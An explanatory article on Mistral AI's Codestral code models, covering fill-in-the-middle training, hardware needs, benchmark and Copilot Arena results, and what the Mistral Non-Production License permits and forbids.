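# Codestral: Mistral AI's 22B Code Model and Its Non-Production License

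## What is Codestral, and how does it complete code?

Codestral is a language model that writes and completes computer code. The French company Mistral AI released it on 29 May 2024 and has since given four more models the same name. Former researchers from Google's DeepMind and from Meta founded Mistral in 2023 to build open-source language models that would compete with OpenAI and Google (Silicon Republic, 2024). In October 2026, Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. The company is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

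A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

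The May 2024 model has 22.2 billion parameters, according to the page *Codestral* in Ollama's model library (Mistral rounds to 22 billion). Its training data covers more than 80 programming languages, according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Codestral-22B-v0.1*. These include Python, Java, C, C++, JavaScript and Bash, and The Decoder (2024) also mentions Swift and Fortran. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Codestral* (2024), lists a context window of 32k, or about 32,000 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both the user's prompt and the model's answer. At roughly ten tokens per line, 32k tokens is about three thousand lines of code. The competitors Mistral chose for comparison at launch had context windows of 4k, 8k or 16k.

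Codestral uses the same weights to follow instructions and to fill in missing code. Users can ask it in plain language to explain a snippet, document it, or write a function. In Mistral's example, the prompt requests a Fibonacci function in Rust, and the model returns a short program with a note that its approach repeats a lot of work. For fill-in-the-middle (FIM), the model generates the code that belongs between a given prefix and suffix, which is what an autocomplete add-on in a code editor needs. Because one model handles both tasks, an editor can run a chat panel and autocomplete while holding only that model in memory.

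Codestral was an open-weight model, so anyone could download the weights, but the license restricted their use. It also scored well for its size. People who didn't want to run it themselves could use it on its provider's servers through an API. The Decoder described two such services at launch. One was for code editors and was free for the first eight weeks. The other was for research, batch jobs and applications, and charged per token.

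### Filling in the middle

Programmers rarely write a file from top to bottom. They go back to add a parameter or rewrite a loop, so the cursor usually has code on both sides. An ordinary language model bases its suggestions only on the code before the cursor.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this at OpenAI without touching the design of the model. They changed the training text instead:

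1. Take a document and cut it at two random places, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Move the middle to the end, so that the order becomes prefix, suffix, middle.
3. Put a special marker token in front of each piece, and an end marker after the last one.
4. Train on the result as on any other text, by predicting each next token.

By the time the model gets to the middle, it has already read the prefix and the suffix. It still predicts only from earlier text, but that text now includes the code that belongs after the gap. Ordinary completion draws the missing code from P(middle | prefix), while fill-in-the-middle draws it from P(middle | prefix, suffix). To use the trained model, a program sends the prefix and the suffix with their markers, and the model writes until it produces the end marker. The paper is the usual reference for the method, though it credits similar procedures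 to earlier work by Donahue, Aghajanyan, Fried and their colleagues.

Bavarian and colleagues tested whether training on rearranged documents makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearrangement. Models trained with half of the documents rearranged predicted ordinary text just as well as those trained only on intact documents. Rearranging 90% of the documents also did no harm, but rearranging all of them did. They also tried 16 ways of teaching a finished model to fill gaps in text. Only one matched a model that had learned this from the start, and it required additional training on half as much text as the original run.

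Where the training text is cut matters too. Models trained only on gaps made of whole lines solved 1.5% of test problems in which the gap could begin or end anywhere, even inside a word, while models trained on cuts between arbitrary characters solved 32.1%. Such gaps are close to the normal case in autocomplete, because the programmer is often halfway through a name when the suggestion appears.

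### One function, worked through

Codestral's prompts reverse the first two pieces. In Ollama's template the suffix comes first, behind a suffix marker, then the prefix, behind a prefix marker, and the prompt ends there. Mistral's model card has a small example, in which the programmer has typed the start of a function and its last line:

```python
def add(
    return sum
```

The cursor stands after the opening bracket. The prefix is `def add(` and the suffix is `return sum`, with its indentation. The prompt therefore runs: suffix marker, `return sum`, prefix marker, `def add(`. All the model has to do next is carry on from the bracket. Leaving out two comments that it also wrote, the finished function is:

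```python
def add(num1, num2):
    sum = num1 + num2
    return sum
```

The second line is there because of the suffix. The function returns `sum`, so the missing code has to create a variable with that name. If the same prefix were followed by `return a+b`, an example suffix in Mistral AI's API reference, *Fim*, the fitting answer would be just `a, b):`. The parameters would need those names, and an intermediate variable would be useless. With no suffix, the API continues from the prompt, and `def add(` could just as well open a method that adds an item to a list.

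Stopping at the right place is the harder part. Bavarian and colleagues found that a common failure is text that follows well from the prefix but never connects to the suffix, and trimming the end doesn't fix it. The model may also continue past the gap and repeat the suffix, so Mistral's sample code cuts the output where the suffix first appears.

Why put the suffix first? Bavarian and colleagues proposed this order mainly for speed. For each token in the prompt, a model computes intermediate values that depend only on the tokens before it, and it can keep those values for the next request. While a programmer types, the prefix grows and the suffix mostly stays put. If the suffix comes first, each keystroke only adds to the end of the prompt and the stored values remain valid. If the prefix comes first, each keystroke changes what stands before the suffix, and the model has to process the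 whole suffix again. (An edit below the cursor spoils the stored values in the suffix-first order, but the authors expected such edits to be rarer.)

Putting the suffix first also improved quality slightly. A model trained on both orders filled single-line gaps correctly 59.5% of the time with the suffix first and 55.0% with the prefix first, probably because the suffix-first order keeps the prefix and the missing code in one unbroken stretch of text. However, a model trained only on the suffix-first order fell from 58.6% to 2.3% when the researchers prompted it with the prefix first. A tool built on such a model therefore needs to match its prompt format exactly.

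### What Mistral has kept to itself

Codestral's prompt order matches the suffix-first variant, so its training probably used a similar recipe, but Mistral hasn't published what share of the documents it rearranged or where it cut them. Silicon Republic reported at launch that the company had not released the original dataset, training code, methodology or details of the architecture. Some of the architecture is public anyway, because a download has to include a configuration file for the software that runs the model. Ollama lists the architecture as "llama", after Meta's Llama models.

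Mistral AI says on its help pages that it does not disclose its training datasets or training logic, in order to protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave the company zero on all of its indicators for training data, including the size of the data and the mix of languages, and zero for the computing power used in training. The report scored a later general-purpose model, Mistral Medium 3, but the policy it quotes covers all of Mistral's models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Codestral's training code is divided among its 80-plus languages, such as whether Python makes up half of it or a tenth, or which repositories the code came from.

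### How much memory it needs

The parameter count gives a good estimate of the hardware. Models usually come with each parameter stored as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes:

22.2 billion × 2 bytes = 44.4 GB

Unofficial Mistral Community's *Codestral-22B-v0.1*, a converted copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has files totaling 44.5 GB, which matches the calculation. The weights have to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the calculations, along with the intermediate values for the text the model is processing. Mistral estimates that this takes 52 GB. In practice, that means a data-center GPU with 80 GB or three consumer cards with 24 GB each. Two such cards, with 48 GB in total, would hold the weights but leave too little memory for long prompts.

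Most people who run models at home first shrink them through quantization, which rounds each parameter to a coarser number and loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights would take up 11.1 GB. Ollama's 4-bit file is 13 GB because the format also stores a scaling factor for every small block of parameters. This version runs with memory left over on a single 24 GB graphics card, or on a laptop whose processor and graphics chip share 32 GB. It also fits on a 16 GB card, but only with short prompts.

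Mistral's documentation gives a higher figure of 26 GB for 4-bit use, which looks wrong. Going from 16 bits to 4 should cut the memory to about a quarter, as it does on Mistral's page for a smaller model (from 20 GB to 5 GB). But 26 GB is half the 16-bit figure of 52 GB, which would be right for an 8-bit version.

### The Codestral line

Mistral numbers its versions by year and month, so the May 2024 model is 24.05. The first related model, Codestral Mamba, came out in July 2024. It uses a design whose computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, in place of the Transformer, the standard design in which each new token draws on all the earlier ones. The model has 7.3 billion parameters, and Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits commercial use. Mistral AI's *Codestral Mamba* (2024) presents it as a step in the company's study of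 new architectures and reports testing it on up to 256k tokens. The API version was available until 6 June 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Codestral Mamba 7B* (2024).

Codestral 25.01 was the real successor. Mistral said it was about twice as fast, thanks to a more efficient architecture and a better tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Its context window is uncertain. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Codestral 25.01*, gives 256k tokens, but the documentation page for the same version, Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2025), lists 128k. For the next version, 25.08, Mistral's documentation again lists 128k, while OpenRouter's reseller listing, *Codestral 2508*, gives 256,000. Mistral doesn't explain the difference on its pages, so 128k is the safer number to plan with.

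Codestral Embed converts code into lists of numbers rather than writing it. Similar pieces of code get similar lists, which lets a search tool find relevant passages in a large codebase. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches new code embedding model that outperforms OpenAI and Cohere* describes this kind of retrieval as its main use. Codestral 25.08 followed two months later, with a narrower role than the original Codestral. Techzine's *Mistral AI launches Codestral 25.08 and complete coding stack* presents fast and accurate completion as one of four components, alongside code search, agents for longer tasks, and editor integration.

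Version 25.08 is still current. Mistral AI's *Changelog*, which runs to 22 October 2026, lists no later Codestral, and the company's *Models Overview* lists 25.08 and Embed as current models and the other three as legacy. After Mistral shut off the API for 24.05, anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run the model. Version 25.01 came without open weights, as the blogger Simon Willison noted at its release in *Codestral 25.01*, so most of its users lost access when the API closed. The exceptions would be companies that had arranged to run it on their own premises.

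| Version | Released | Purpose | Context window | API status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 24.05 | 29 May 2024 | Code completion and instructions | 32k | Retired 16 June 2025 |
| Codestral Mamba | 16 July 2024 | Research on a new architecture | 256k | Retired 6 June 2025 |
| Codestral 25.01 | 13 January 2025 | Faster completion, correction, test writing | 256k announced, 128k in documentation | Retired 30 November 2025 |
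| Codestral Embed | 28 May 2025 | Code search and retrieval | 8k | Available |
| Codestral 25.08 | 30 July 2025 | Fast completion in editors | 128k in documentation, 256k at a reseller | Available, current version |

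## How good was Codestral, and what do its scores show?

The first Codestral was a strong model for its size. It wrote short functions about as well as open-weight models with 33 and 70 billion parameters, and it was better than they were at continuing a file when the prompt included a lot of surrounding code. An older model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat it at filling in a single missing line. Codestral 25.01 caught up on that task but did badly on a harder test of whole programming exercises.

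Most of Mistral's claims rest on five benchmarks:

- HumanEval has 164 Python problems. The model writes a function from a short description, and the answer counts if it passes the problem's tests.
- MBPP works the same way, with short beginner-level Python tasks.
- RepoBench is about next-line prediction, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes it. The model continues a file from a real project, and the prompt can include code from the project's other files.
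- In Spider, the model turns a question in plain English into a database query in the language SQL.
- HumanEvalFIM tests fill-in-the-middle on single-line gaps in Python, Java and JavaScript, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025).

HumanEval and MBPP scores are pass@1, the share of problems for which the first answer passes the tests. RepoBench scores are exact match, the share of completions identical to the original code. Mistral has reported HumanEvalFIM scores using both metrics, and the results differ by about ten points.

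### The launch claims

In May 2024 Mistral compared Codestral with DeepSeek Coder 33B and two Meta models, CodeLlama 70B and Llama 3 70B. Codestral scored 81.1% on HumanEval in Python and 34.0% on RepoBench. Neowin's *France-based Mistral AI launches its first coding LLM* reported that it lost on two benchmarks, scoring 78.2% on MBPP against DeepSeek's 80.2% and 63.5% on Spider against Llama 3's 67.1%. Llama 3 was also slightly ahead on HumanEval in C++, C# and TypeScript, according to Windows Report's *Mistral AI's Codestral LLM can handle over 80 programming languages*, so Neowin's claim that Codestral won everything else isn't quite right. Codestral's average across languages was only 0.3 points higher than Llama 3's 61.2%.

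Mistral published a new benchmark table with Codestral 25.01 in January 2025. It kept the original Codestral's scores on HumanEval in Python, MBPP, Spider and RepoBench, and dropped Llama 3. The original model's HumanEval average rose from 61.5%, as listed in DeepBenchmark's *Codestral-22B*, to 65.6%, although the model hadn't changed. This is partly because the launch average included PHP, as Maginative's *Mistral Unveils Codestral, an AI Code Assistant Trained on 80+ Programming Languages* reported, while the January average included JavaScript instead.

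Codestral's scores for individual languages also seem to have changed. *ExecRepoBench* (2024), a paper on code completion, lists Codestral at 63.3% in Java, while Mistral's January table lists the same model at 78.5%. The paper's Codestral row probably comes from the launch table, since the HumanEval, MBPP and C# figures match Mistral's to the decimal and the JavaScript cell is empty.

### What six problems are worth

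HumanEval has only 164 problems. Codestral solved 133 of them (81.1%), six more than DeepSeek Coder 33B, which solved 127 (77.4%).

Suppose the 164 problems are a random draw from all the problems of this kind that someone could have written. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different:

√(0.811 × 0.189 / 164) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 points

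The 95% range for Codestral's score, about two standard errors either way, runs from 75% to 87%, which includes DeepSeek's score. Codestral's 3.7-point lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is about 4.5 points if their errors are independent.

The two scores aren't quite independent, because both models answered the same problems. If Codestral solved everything DeepSeek solved plus six more, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points and the lead would look real. If Codestral solved 18 problems that DeepSeek missed, and DeepSeek solved 12 that Codestral missed, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the lead could easily be luck. The second case seems more likely for models from two different companies, but we can't tell from the totals alone. Codestral's 23-problem lead over CodeLlama 70B is too big to be luck.

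DeepSeek retested the models for *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), using the same prompts and scripts for each, and got a different order. On HumanEval in Python, Codestral scored 78.1%, DeepSeek Coder 33B 79.3% and Llama 3 70B 81.1%. Across Python and seven other common languages, Codestral scored 70.2%, DeepSeek Coder 69.2% and Llama 3 65.5%. Both companies' results suggest that Codestral is about as good as DeepSeek Coder 33B, with two thirds of the parameters.

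The retest also shows why scores from different tables shouldn't be compared. Codestral scored 77.2% on C# in DeepSeek's test but 43.7% in Mistral's. Every model in Mistral's table does poorly on C#, so the cause is probably Mistral's test setup.

### Long files and missing lines

DeepSeek was promoting a rival model and had no reason to flatter Codestral, so the results in Codestral's favor are worth taking seriously. On LiveCodeBench, which collects recent problems from programming contests, Codestral scored 31.0%, against 22.5% for DeepSeek Coder 33B and 28.7% for Llama 3. On RepoBench in Python it led DeepSeek Coder by 46.1% to 39.1%, and the lead grew with the length of the prompt:

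| Prompt length (tokens) | Codestral | DeepSeek Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|
| 2k | 42.1% | 39.7% |
| 4k | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| 8k | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| 12k | 46.6% | 36.9% |
| 16k | 51.5% | 38.5% |

The Decoder linked Codestral's RepoBench lead at launch to its 32k context window. That plausibly explains its lead over CodeLlama 70B, which has a 4k window and scored 11.4% in Mistral's table. It doesn't explain the lead over DeepSeek Coder, whose 16k window was large enough for all of these prompts. Codestral seems to have made better use of long Python files. But in Java, the two models were within a point of each other on average, and the gap didn't widen.

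DeepSeek tested only on code from December 2023, because its own training data ended before then. Codestral came out five months later, and Mistral hasn't disclosed when its training data ends, so that data may include some of the test code.

Mistral and DeepSeek report nearly the same scores for filling in a single missing line of code. Mistral's January table gives the first Codestral an exact-match average of 82.1% and DeepSeek Coder 33B 85.3%. DeepSeek's figures, averaged the same way, are 82.1% and 85.2%. Even OpenAI's fill-in-the-middle API, which ran the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored higher than the first Codestral, at 83.7%. At launch, Mistral compared Codestral with DeepSeek Coder on pass@1 instead of exact match, according to Blockchain News.

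Exact match is the stricter measure. If the original line is `sum = num1 + num2` and the model writes `sum = num2 + num1`, the function still works, but the completion isn't an exact match. Pass@1 counts any completion that passes the tests, including wrong code that the tests don't catch. Codestral 25.01 scored 85.9% on exact match and 95.3% on pass@1, so nearly one completion in ten passed the tests with a line that differed from the original.

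### Codestral 25.01 and its chosen rivals

These are the scores in percent from Mistral's January 2025 table:

| Test | Codestral 24.05 | Codestral 25.01 | DeepSeek Coder 33B | DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 81.1 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval, seven languages | 65.6 | 71.4 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
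| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 51.3 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.5 | 37.9 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 20.0 |
| RepoBench | 34.0 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Spider | 63.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 37.0 |
| CanItEdit (changing existing code) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 29.5 |
| HumanEvalFIM, exact match | 82.1 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 84.1 | – |

The new version improved on almost everything in the table. Any single gain could be noise (86.6% on HumanEval is nine more problems solved than before), but so many gains in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. Mistral AI gave no timings for the doubled speed.

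The exception is Java, where the score fell from 78.5% to 72.8%, though that may not be a real decline. DeepSeek reported a Java score of 71.5% for the first Codestral, and Mistral itself apparently reported 63.3% at launch. Both are lower than 72.8%, so the 78.5% looks like an outlier.

Mistral called Codestral 25.01 "the clear leader for coding in its weight class" and state of the art for fill-in-the-middle. The first claim depends on which models are counted in that class. Mistral compared 25.01 only with models below 100 billion parameters and did not give its parameter count. That excluded the full DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for which DeepSeek reported 90.2% on HumanEval. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token, about as many as the first Codestral. The fill-in-the-middle claim rests on a lead of 0.6 points over DeepSeek Coder 33B, which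 was more than a year old by then.

The more serious omission is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters and so belongs in the class by Mistral's own rule. *ExecRepoBench*, published the month before, reports that it scored 92.7% on HumanEval and 90.2% on MBPP, compared with 86.6% and 80.2% for 25.01. The figures come from different tables, but a ten-point gap on MBPP is hard to explain by differences in test set-up, so 25.01 probably wasn't the leader at writing functions from scratch.

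### First, joint first and second in Copilot Arena

Copilot Arena comes closer to everyday use than any of these benchmarks. It is a free add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, that shows programmers two completions from different models as they work, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower, and the accepted completion gets the vote. The add-on waits until both are ready and randomizes which goes on top. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models, collected over three months.

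The first Codestral ranked third in Copilot Arena, behind DeepSeek's code model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ahead of GPT-4o and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is the best independent evidence that Codestral was good at code completion. If anything, the ranking understates the model's quality, because the faster completion always has to wait for the slower one before users see either. In the first standings, published in LMArena's *Copilot Arena* post in November 2024, Codestral's median response time was 1.01 seconds, compared with 2.13 for DeepSeek and 2.29 for Claude.

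The votes are noisy, however, because users picked the upper completion 86% of the time. Randomizing the order keeps this from favoring any one model, but votes based on position say little about quality, so the models' scores are close together. The ranking also had almost no correlation with the static benchmarks that Chi and colleagues checked, including LiveCodeBench. With only ten models, that correlation is uncertain, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points on HumanEval.

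When Codestral 25.01 joined the arena in January 2025, Mistral announced that it was debuting at number one. Simon Willison described the same result as joint first with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, and The Decoder put it second, behind those two. The arena gives each model a score with a 95% confidence interval and ranks it by how many other models have intervals entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share first place even if their scores differ. Willison's description is accurate. Mistral didn't mention the tie, and The Decoder probably went by the order of the scores.

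LMArena, which hosts the rankings, also announced a 12-point gain over the first Codestral, in a post that TestingCatalog (2025) reproduced. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that users prefer the new model's completion to the old one's is then:

1 / (1 + 10^(−12/400)) ≈ 0.517

That is barely better than a coin toss, and the gain didn't last. In the standings of 29 May 2025 on LMArena's *Copilot Arena* (2025) page, after 32,101 votes, both Codestrals score 1001. The new model, 25.01, still ranks first and the old one second, but only because 25.01 has fewer votes and therefore a wider interval. With 2,180 votes, its interval reaches 1014 and overlaps with that of the leader, DeepSeek V2.5, which starts at 1012. The old model's interval, based on 5,744 votes, stops at 1007. With more votes at the same score, 25.01 would probably have dropped to second too.

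### Harder tests

Codestral did much worse on tasks that went beyond code completion. Aider is a tool for programming in conversation with a model, and its "polyglot" benchmark has 225 difficult exercises in six languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results if the first fails. Codestral 25.01 solved 11%, or about 25 exercises. Willison listed it alongside Qwen2.5-Coder 32B at 16%, DeepSeek V3 at 48% and OpenAI's o1 at 62%. The gap to Qwen is small enough to be chance, but the gaps to DeepSeek V3 and o1 are much larger.

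The first Codestral scored 51.1% on an older Aider test in DeepSeek's paper. 25.01's lower score on the polyglot version doesn't show that it was a worse model, because the tests differ. The older test had 133 Python tasks, and the polyglot version consists of exercises that few models could solve, according to Steel.dev. SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a reported problem in a real codebase, is a better guide to the first model's limits. DeepSeek measured 2.7% for Codestral and 26.7% for GPT-4o.

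*ExecRepoBench* reports a poor code completion result for Codestral, but the result deserves little weight. The researchers removed pieces of code from 50 Python projects and ran the projects' tests on what the models filled in. The first Codestral passed 23.3% of the time and DeepSeek Coder 33B passed 32.8%. However, Codestral's completions bore almost no resemblance to the original code (10 on a scale of 100, against 46 for DeepSeek), and the same was true of several other capable models. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder also beat its 15-billion-parameter successor by 11 points. The most likely explanation is that the prompt format didn't suit some of the models. Bavarian and colleagues had already shown that putting the prefix and suffix in the wrong order can badly hurt performance.

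### Version 25.08 and completion in 2026

For Codestral 25.08, Mistral switched from benchmarks to usage figures. Techzine reported that programmers accepted 30% more suggestions than before and kept 10% more code after editing. It also reported half as many runaway generations, which it describes as outputs containing one error after another.

These figures are closer to what a programmer cares about than a HumanEval score, but they are harder to check. All three are relative changes, given without a baseline. A 30% increase could take the acceptance rate from 20% to 26% or from 40% to 52%. An editor can also raise the rate without a better model by showing only high-confidence suggestions. The Copilot Arena standings of May 2025 predate Codestral 25.08, so they can't confirm the gain.

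Public tests of code completion have changed too. A score of 95.3% pass@1 on filling single-line gaps leaves little room to tell good models apart. The newer benchmarks in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) mostly cover whole repositories, and one, SecRepoBench, tests whether completions in C and C++ are secure.

The industry's attention has shifted to agents that carry out whole tasks. GPT-5 solved 88% of the Aider exercises, according to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot*, compared with 11% for Codestral 25.01. Mistral's coding releases since Codestral 25.08 include the coding model Devstral 2, the general-purpose models Small 4 and Medium 3.5, and the agent Vibe, according to its changelog.

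A specialized completion model is no longer necessarily the cheap option. Mistral AI lists Codestral 25.08 at $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. In October 2026 it began offering GLM 5.3 Flash, a model for coding agents from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $0.15 and $0.50.

General models can also learn the format from a prompt. Chi and colleagues raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on fill-in-the-middle problems from 56% to 73% by having it repeat some of the surrounding code, which they then trimmed off. Speed is the specialist model's remaining advantage, and it matters a lot in an editor. The longer the arena's users had to wait, the less often they accepted either suggestion.

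## What does the Non-Production License permit and forbid?

The Mistral AI Non-Production License (MNPL) lets anyone download, run and modify the first Codestral for testing, research, personal projects or evaluation, as long as they keep it out of production. It forbids using the model for ordinary work at a company or offering it as part of a commercial service, even a free one. It is less clear whether the license also restricts the code that Codestral generates. Press reports at launch said it does, but the main clause on usage doesn't mention generated code. This hardly matters for an employee, because running the model for everyday work is probably already a breach.

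Mistral AI (2024) introduced the license on the same day as the model and summarized it as permitting non-commercial use and research. The binding text is version 0.1 of the license, linked from Mistral AI's model card. mrfakename's thread *License* on Hugging Face quotes clauses 3.2 and 3.3, which set the limits on use, and Simon Willison quotes the same text of 3.2. Press reports add one phrase about employees. None of these excerpts includes the license's definitions of "Personal" and "Non-Production Environment", and several of the harder cases depend on those definitions.

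The best guide to the other clauses is the Mistral AI Research License (MRL), which the company used for later models. Both licenses begin with the same headings and have a "Usage Limitation" at 3.2, and the MNPL's clause 3.3 appears almost word for word at the top of the MRL. They are also about the same length, based on the 12 kB MNPL file that Ollama ships with the weights. The remaining clauses are probably similar too, but they could differ in important ways.

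### Whom it binds and what rights it grants

The MRL applies to any use of the model, wherever the user got the copy. Someone who downloads a compressed version from a third party is bound just like someone who got the original from Mistral. Accessing or using the model counts as acceptance, so no signature is needed. An employee with the authority to do so can accept for their employer, who then becomes the licensee.

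Subject to the limits on use, licensees get a free, worldwide right to use and copy the model, pass on copies, and create Derivatives (modified or fine-tuned versions, or works based on the model). They can't transfer their rights or grant them to others. If a student gives a classmate a copy, the classmate's rights come directly from Mistral, under the same license. The student must make the license text available and keep a notice file that names Mistral as the licensor.

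People who make Derivatives can add their own terms, but those terms can't permit commercial use. Clause 3.2 of the MNPL covers Derivatives "whether or not created by Mistral AI", so releasing a fine-tuned Codestral under Apache 2.0 doesn't give anyone permission to use it commercially. People who make Derivatives must also state prominently that they modified the model, and they can't present the result as an official Mistral product.

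### What counts as non-production use

Clause 3.2 allows use only "for testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". On the most natural reading, a use must both serve one of these four purposes and take place outside production. In software, production normally means the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test copy.

"Personal" and "Non-Production Environments" are capitalized, so they have special definitions, which could be narrower than the everyday meaning. The MRL excludes anything connected, even indirectly, to commercial activities or business operations, and "Personal" might exclude the same things. "Testing", "research" and "evaluation" are in lower case, so they probably have their ordinary meaning.

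"Non-production" is not quite the same as "non-commercial", the term Mistral's summary uses. A bank can test Codestral before deciding whether to buy a license, even though its motive is commercial, because the license permits evaluation. A charity that runs Codestral behind a public help page makes no money from it, but this is still production use because the page is a live service with real users.

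Clause 3.2 also forbids supplying the model or a Derivative "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. A hosted service counts as supply even though its users never receive the weights. Putting the model "behind a software layer", for example inside an app, also counts. A company that gives away a Codestral chatbot to attract customers would breach the license.

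Under clause 3.3, anyone who wants to use the model for a purpose the license doesn't expressly authorize has to ask Mistral for a separate license, which Mistral can refuse at its sole discretion.

### Does it restrict the generated code?

TechCrunch reported at launch that the license prohibits commercial use of both Codestral and its outputs, a report carried by Slashdot in *Mistral Releases Codestral, Its First Generative AI Model For Code* (2024). Maginative reported the same, as did ETCentric, which was relaying TechCrunch. BigDATAwire (2024) described limits on the use of the model and on internal use by employees.

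The two clauses quoted from the MNPL don't support the claim about outputs. The differences from the MRL are easiest to see side by side:

| | MNPL | MRL |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Testing, research, personal use, evaluation | Personal, scientific or academic research |
| Required setting | Outside production | No connection to commercial activities or business operations |
| Covered by the usage limit | Models and Derivatives | Models, Derivatives and Outputs |
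| Uses that may need a separate license | Those of models and Derivatives | Those of models, Derivatives and Outputs |
| Free supply by a company | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Mistral added Outputs to the MRL in both places where its text can be compared with the MNPL's. The MNPL may not have restricted generated code, with Mistral deciding to do so later, or Mistral may always have meant to restrict it and made the wording clearer. The MRL also has a separate clause, 4.2, that applies the usage limits to Outputs. If the MNPL has a similar sentence, TechCrunch was right. Its reporter had evidently read beyond clause 3.2, since the story quotes the phrase about employees.

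Generated code probably doesn't count as a Derivative under the MRL, because the license lists Outputs separately and wouldn't need to if Derivatives already included them. Still, someone could stretch the definition of a Derivative, which includes any "work based on the Mistral Model", to cover a function the model wrote. The claim about outputs therefore depends on the MNPL's own Outputs clause. A company that hasn't checked that clause should assume the press reports are correct.

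### Why an employee may be in breach anyway

Clause 3.2 restricts running the model, which an employee must do to generate code. Writing features for an employer's product isn't testing, research, personal use or evaluation in the ordinary sense of those words. The breach would happen when the employee generates the code, even if the company later throws it away.

TechCrunch also reports that the license makes an exception for "development", but quotes it as banning "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". A company therefore can't get around the license by calling its programmers' daily work development.

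Suppose a student uses Codestral to write a date-parsing function for a hobby project, then copies it into her employer's product a year later. She ran the model for personal use, and clause 3.2 doesn't say what she can do with the function afterward, so she is in breach only if the license restricts Outputs. A colleague who uses Codestral to generate the same function for the product is probably in breach even if the license doesn't restrict Outputs, because he used the model for company work.

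In the Hugging Face thread *Can I use the model's output code to develop software*, nib12345, who builds websites for a company, asked whether the generated code could go into a commercial website. The only response advised staying away from these models and quoted clauses 3.2 and 3.3, but nobody from Mistral replied. The answer is almost certainly no if the developer generates the code at work for that website.

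### What happens after a breach

Under the MRL, Mistral can terminate the license of anyone who breaks its terms. That person then has to stop using the model and all Derivatives and permanently delete every copy. Mistral can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it would have to either rely on the user to comply or go to court. French law governs the license, and the courts of Paris have exclusive jurisdiction.

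The deletion clause doesn't mention Outputs, and Mistral claims no ownership of them. If the MNPL has the same terms, a company that broke the license would have to delete Codestral but might be able to keep the code it had already generated with the model. Mistral could still sue over the breach.

Under the MRL, licensees also lose their license on the day they sue Mistral, or anyone else, claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property. This is particularly relevant to programmers, whose published code may be in the training data. The license otherwise has no end date. If the MNPL is the same, people who downloaded Codestral in 2024 can keep using it for research, even though Mistral has retired the API version.

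### Six cases

The clause numbers in this table refer to the MNPL unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Result | Deciding clause | Unclear if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's hobby project | Permitted | 3.2, personal use | The finished project runs Codestral for the public |
| A university experiment | Permitted | 3.2, research | A company pays for it or plans to use the results |
| A company's trial before purchase | Permitted in a test setting | 3.2, evaluation | Employees do real work during the trial |
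| Autocomplete in a developer's paid work | Forbidden | 3.2, permitted purposes, and the reported employee ban | – |
| A free hosted service | Forbidden for a company | 3.2, ban on commercial supply | A private individual runs it |
| A fine-tuned copy posted online | Permitted for non-commercial sharing, with the same limits on use | 3.2, Derivatives, and probably a clause like the MRL's 2.3 | A company posts it free of charge |

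For the hobby project, it matters whether Codestral only helps write the software or also runs as part of it. A student who uses Codestral to write a game and then puts the game online has published only Outputs. If the game sends players' requests to Codestral while they play, the model is running in a live product. That may still be personal use, but it's hard to call it non-production.

The university has the easiest case as long as it sticks to research. For example, a team could measure how often Codestral writes insecure code and publish the results. A campus-wide coding assistant would be different, because students would depend on it as a live service. Research sponsored by a company is harder to judge. The MRL rules out research with even an indirect link to business, but the quoted parts of the MNPL contain no such limit.

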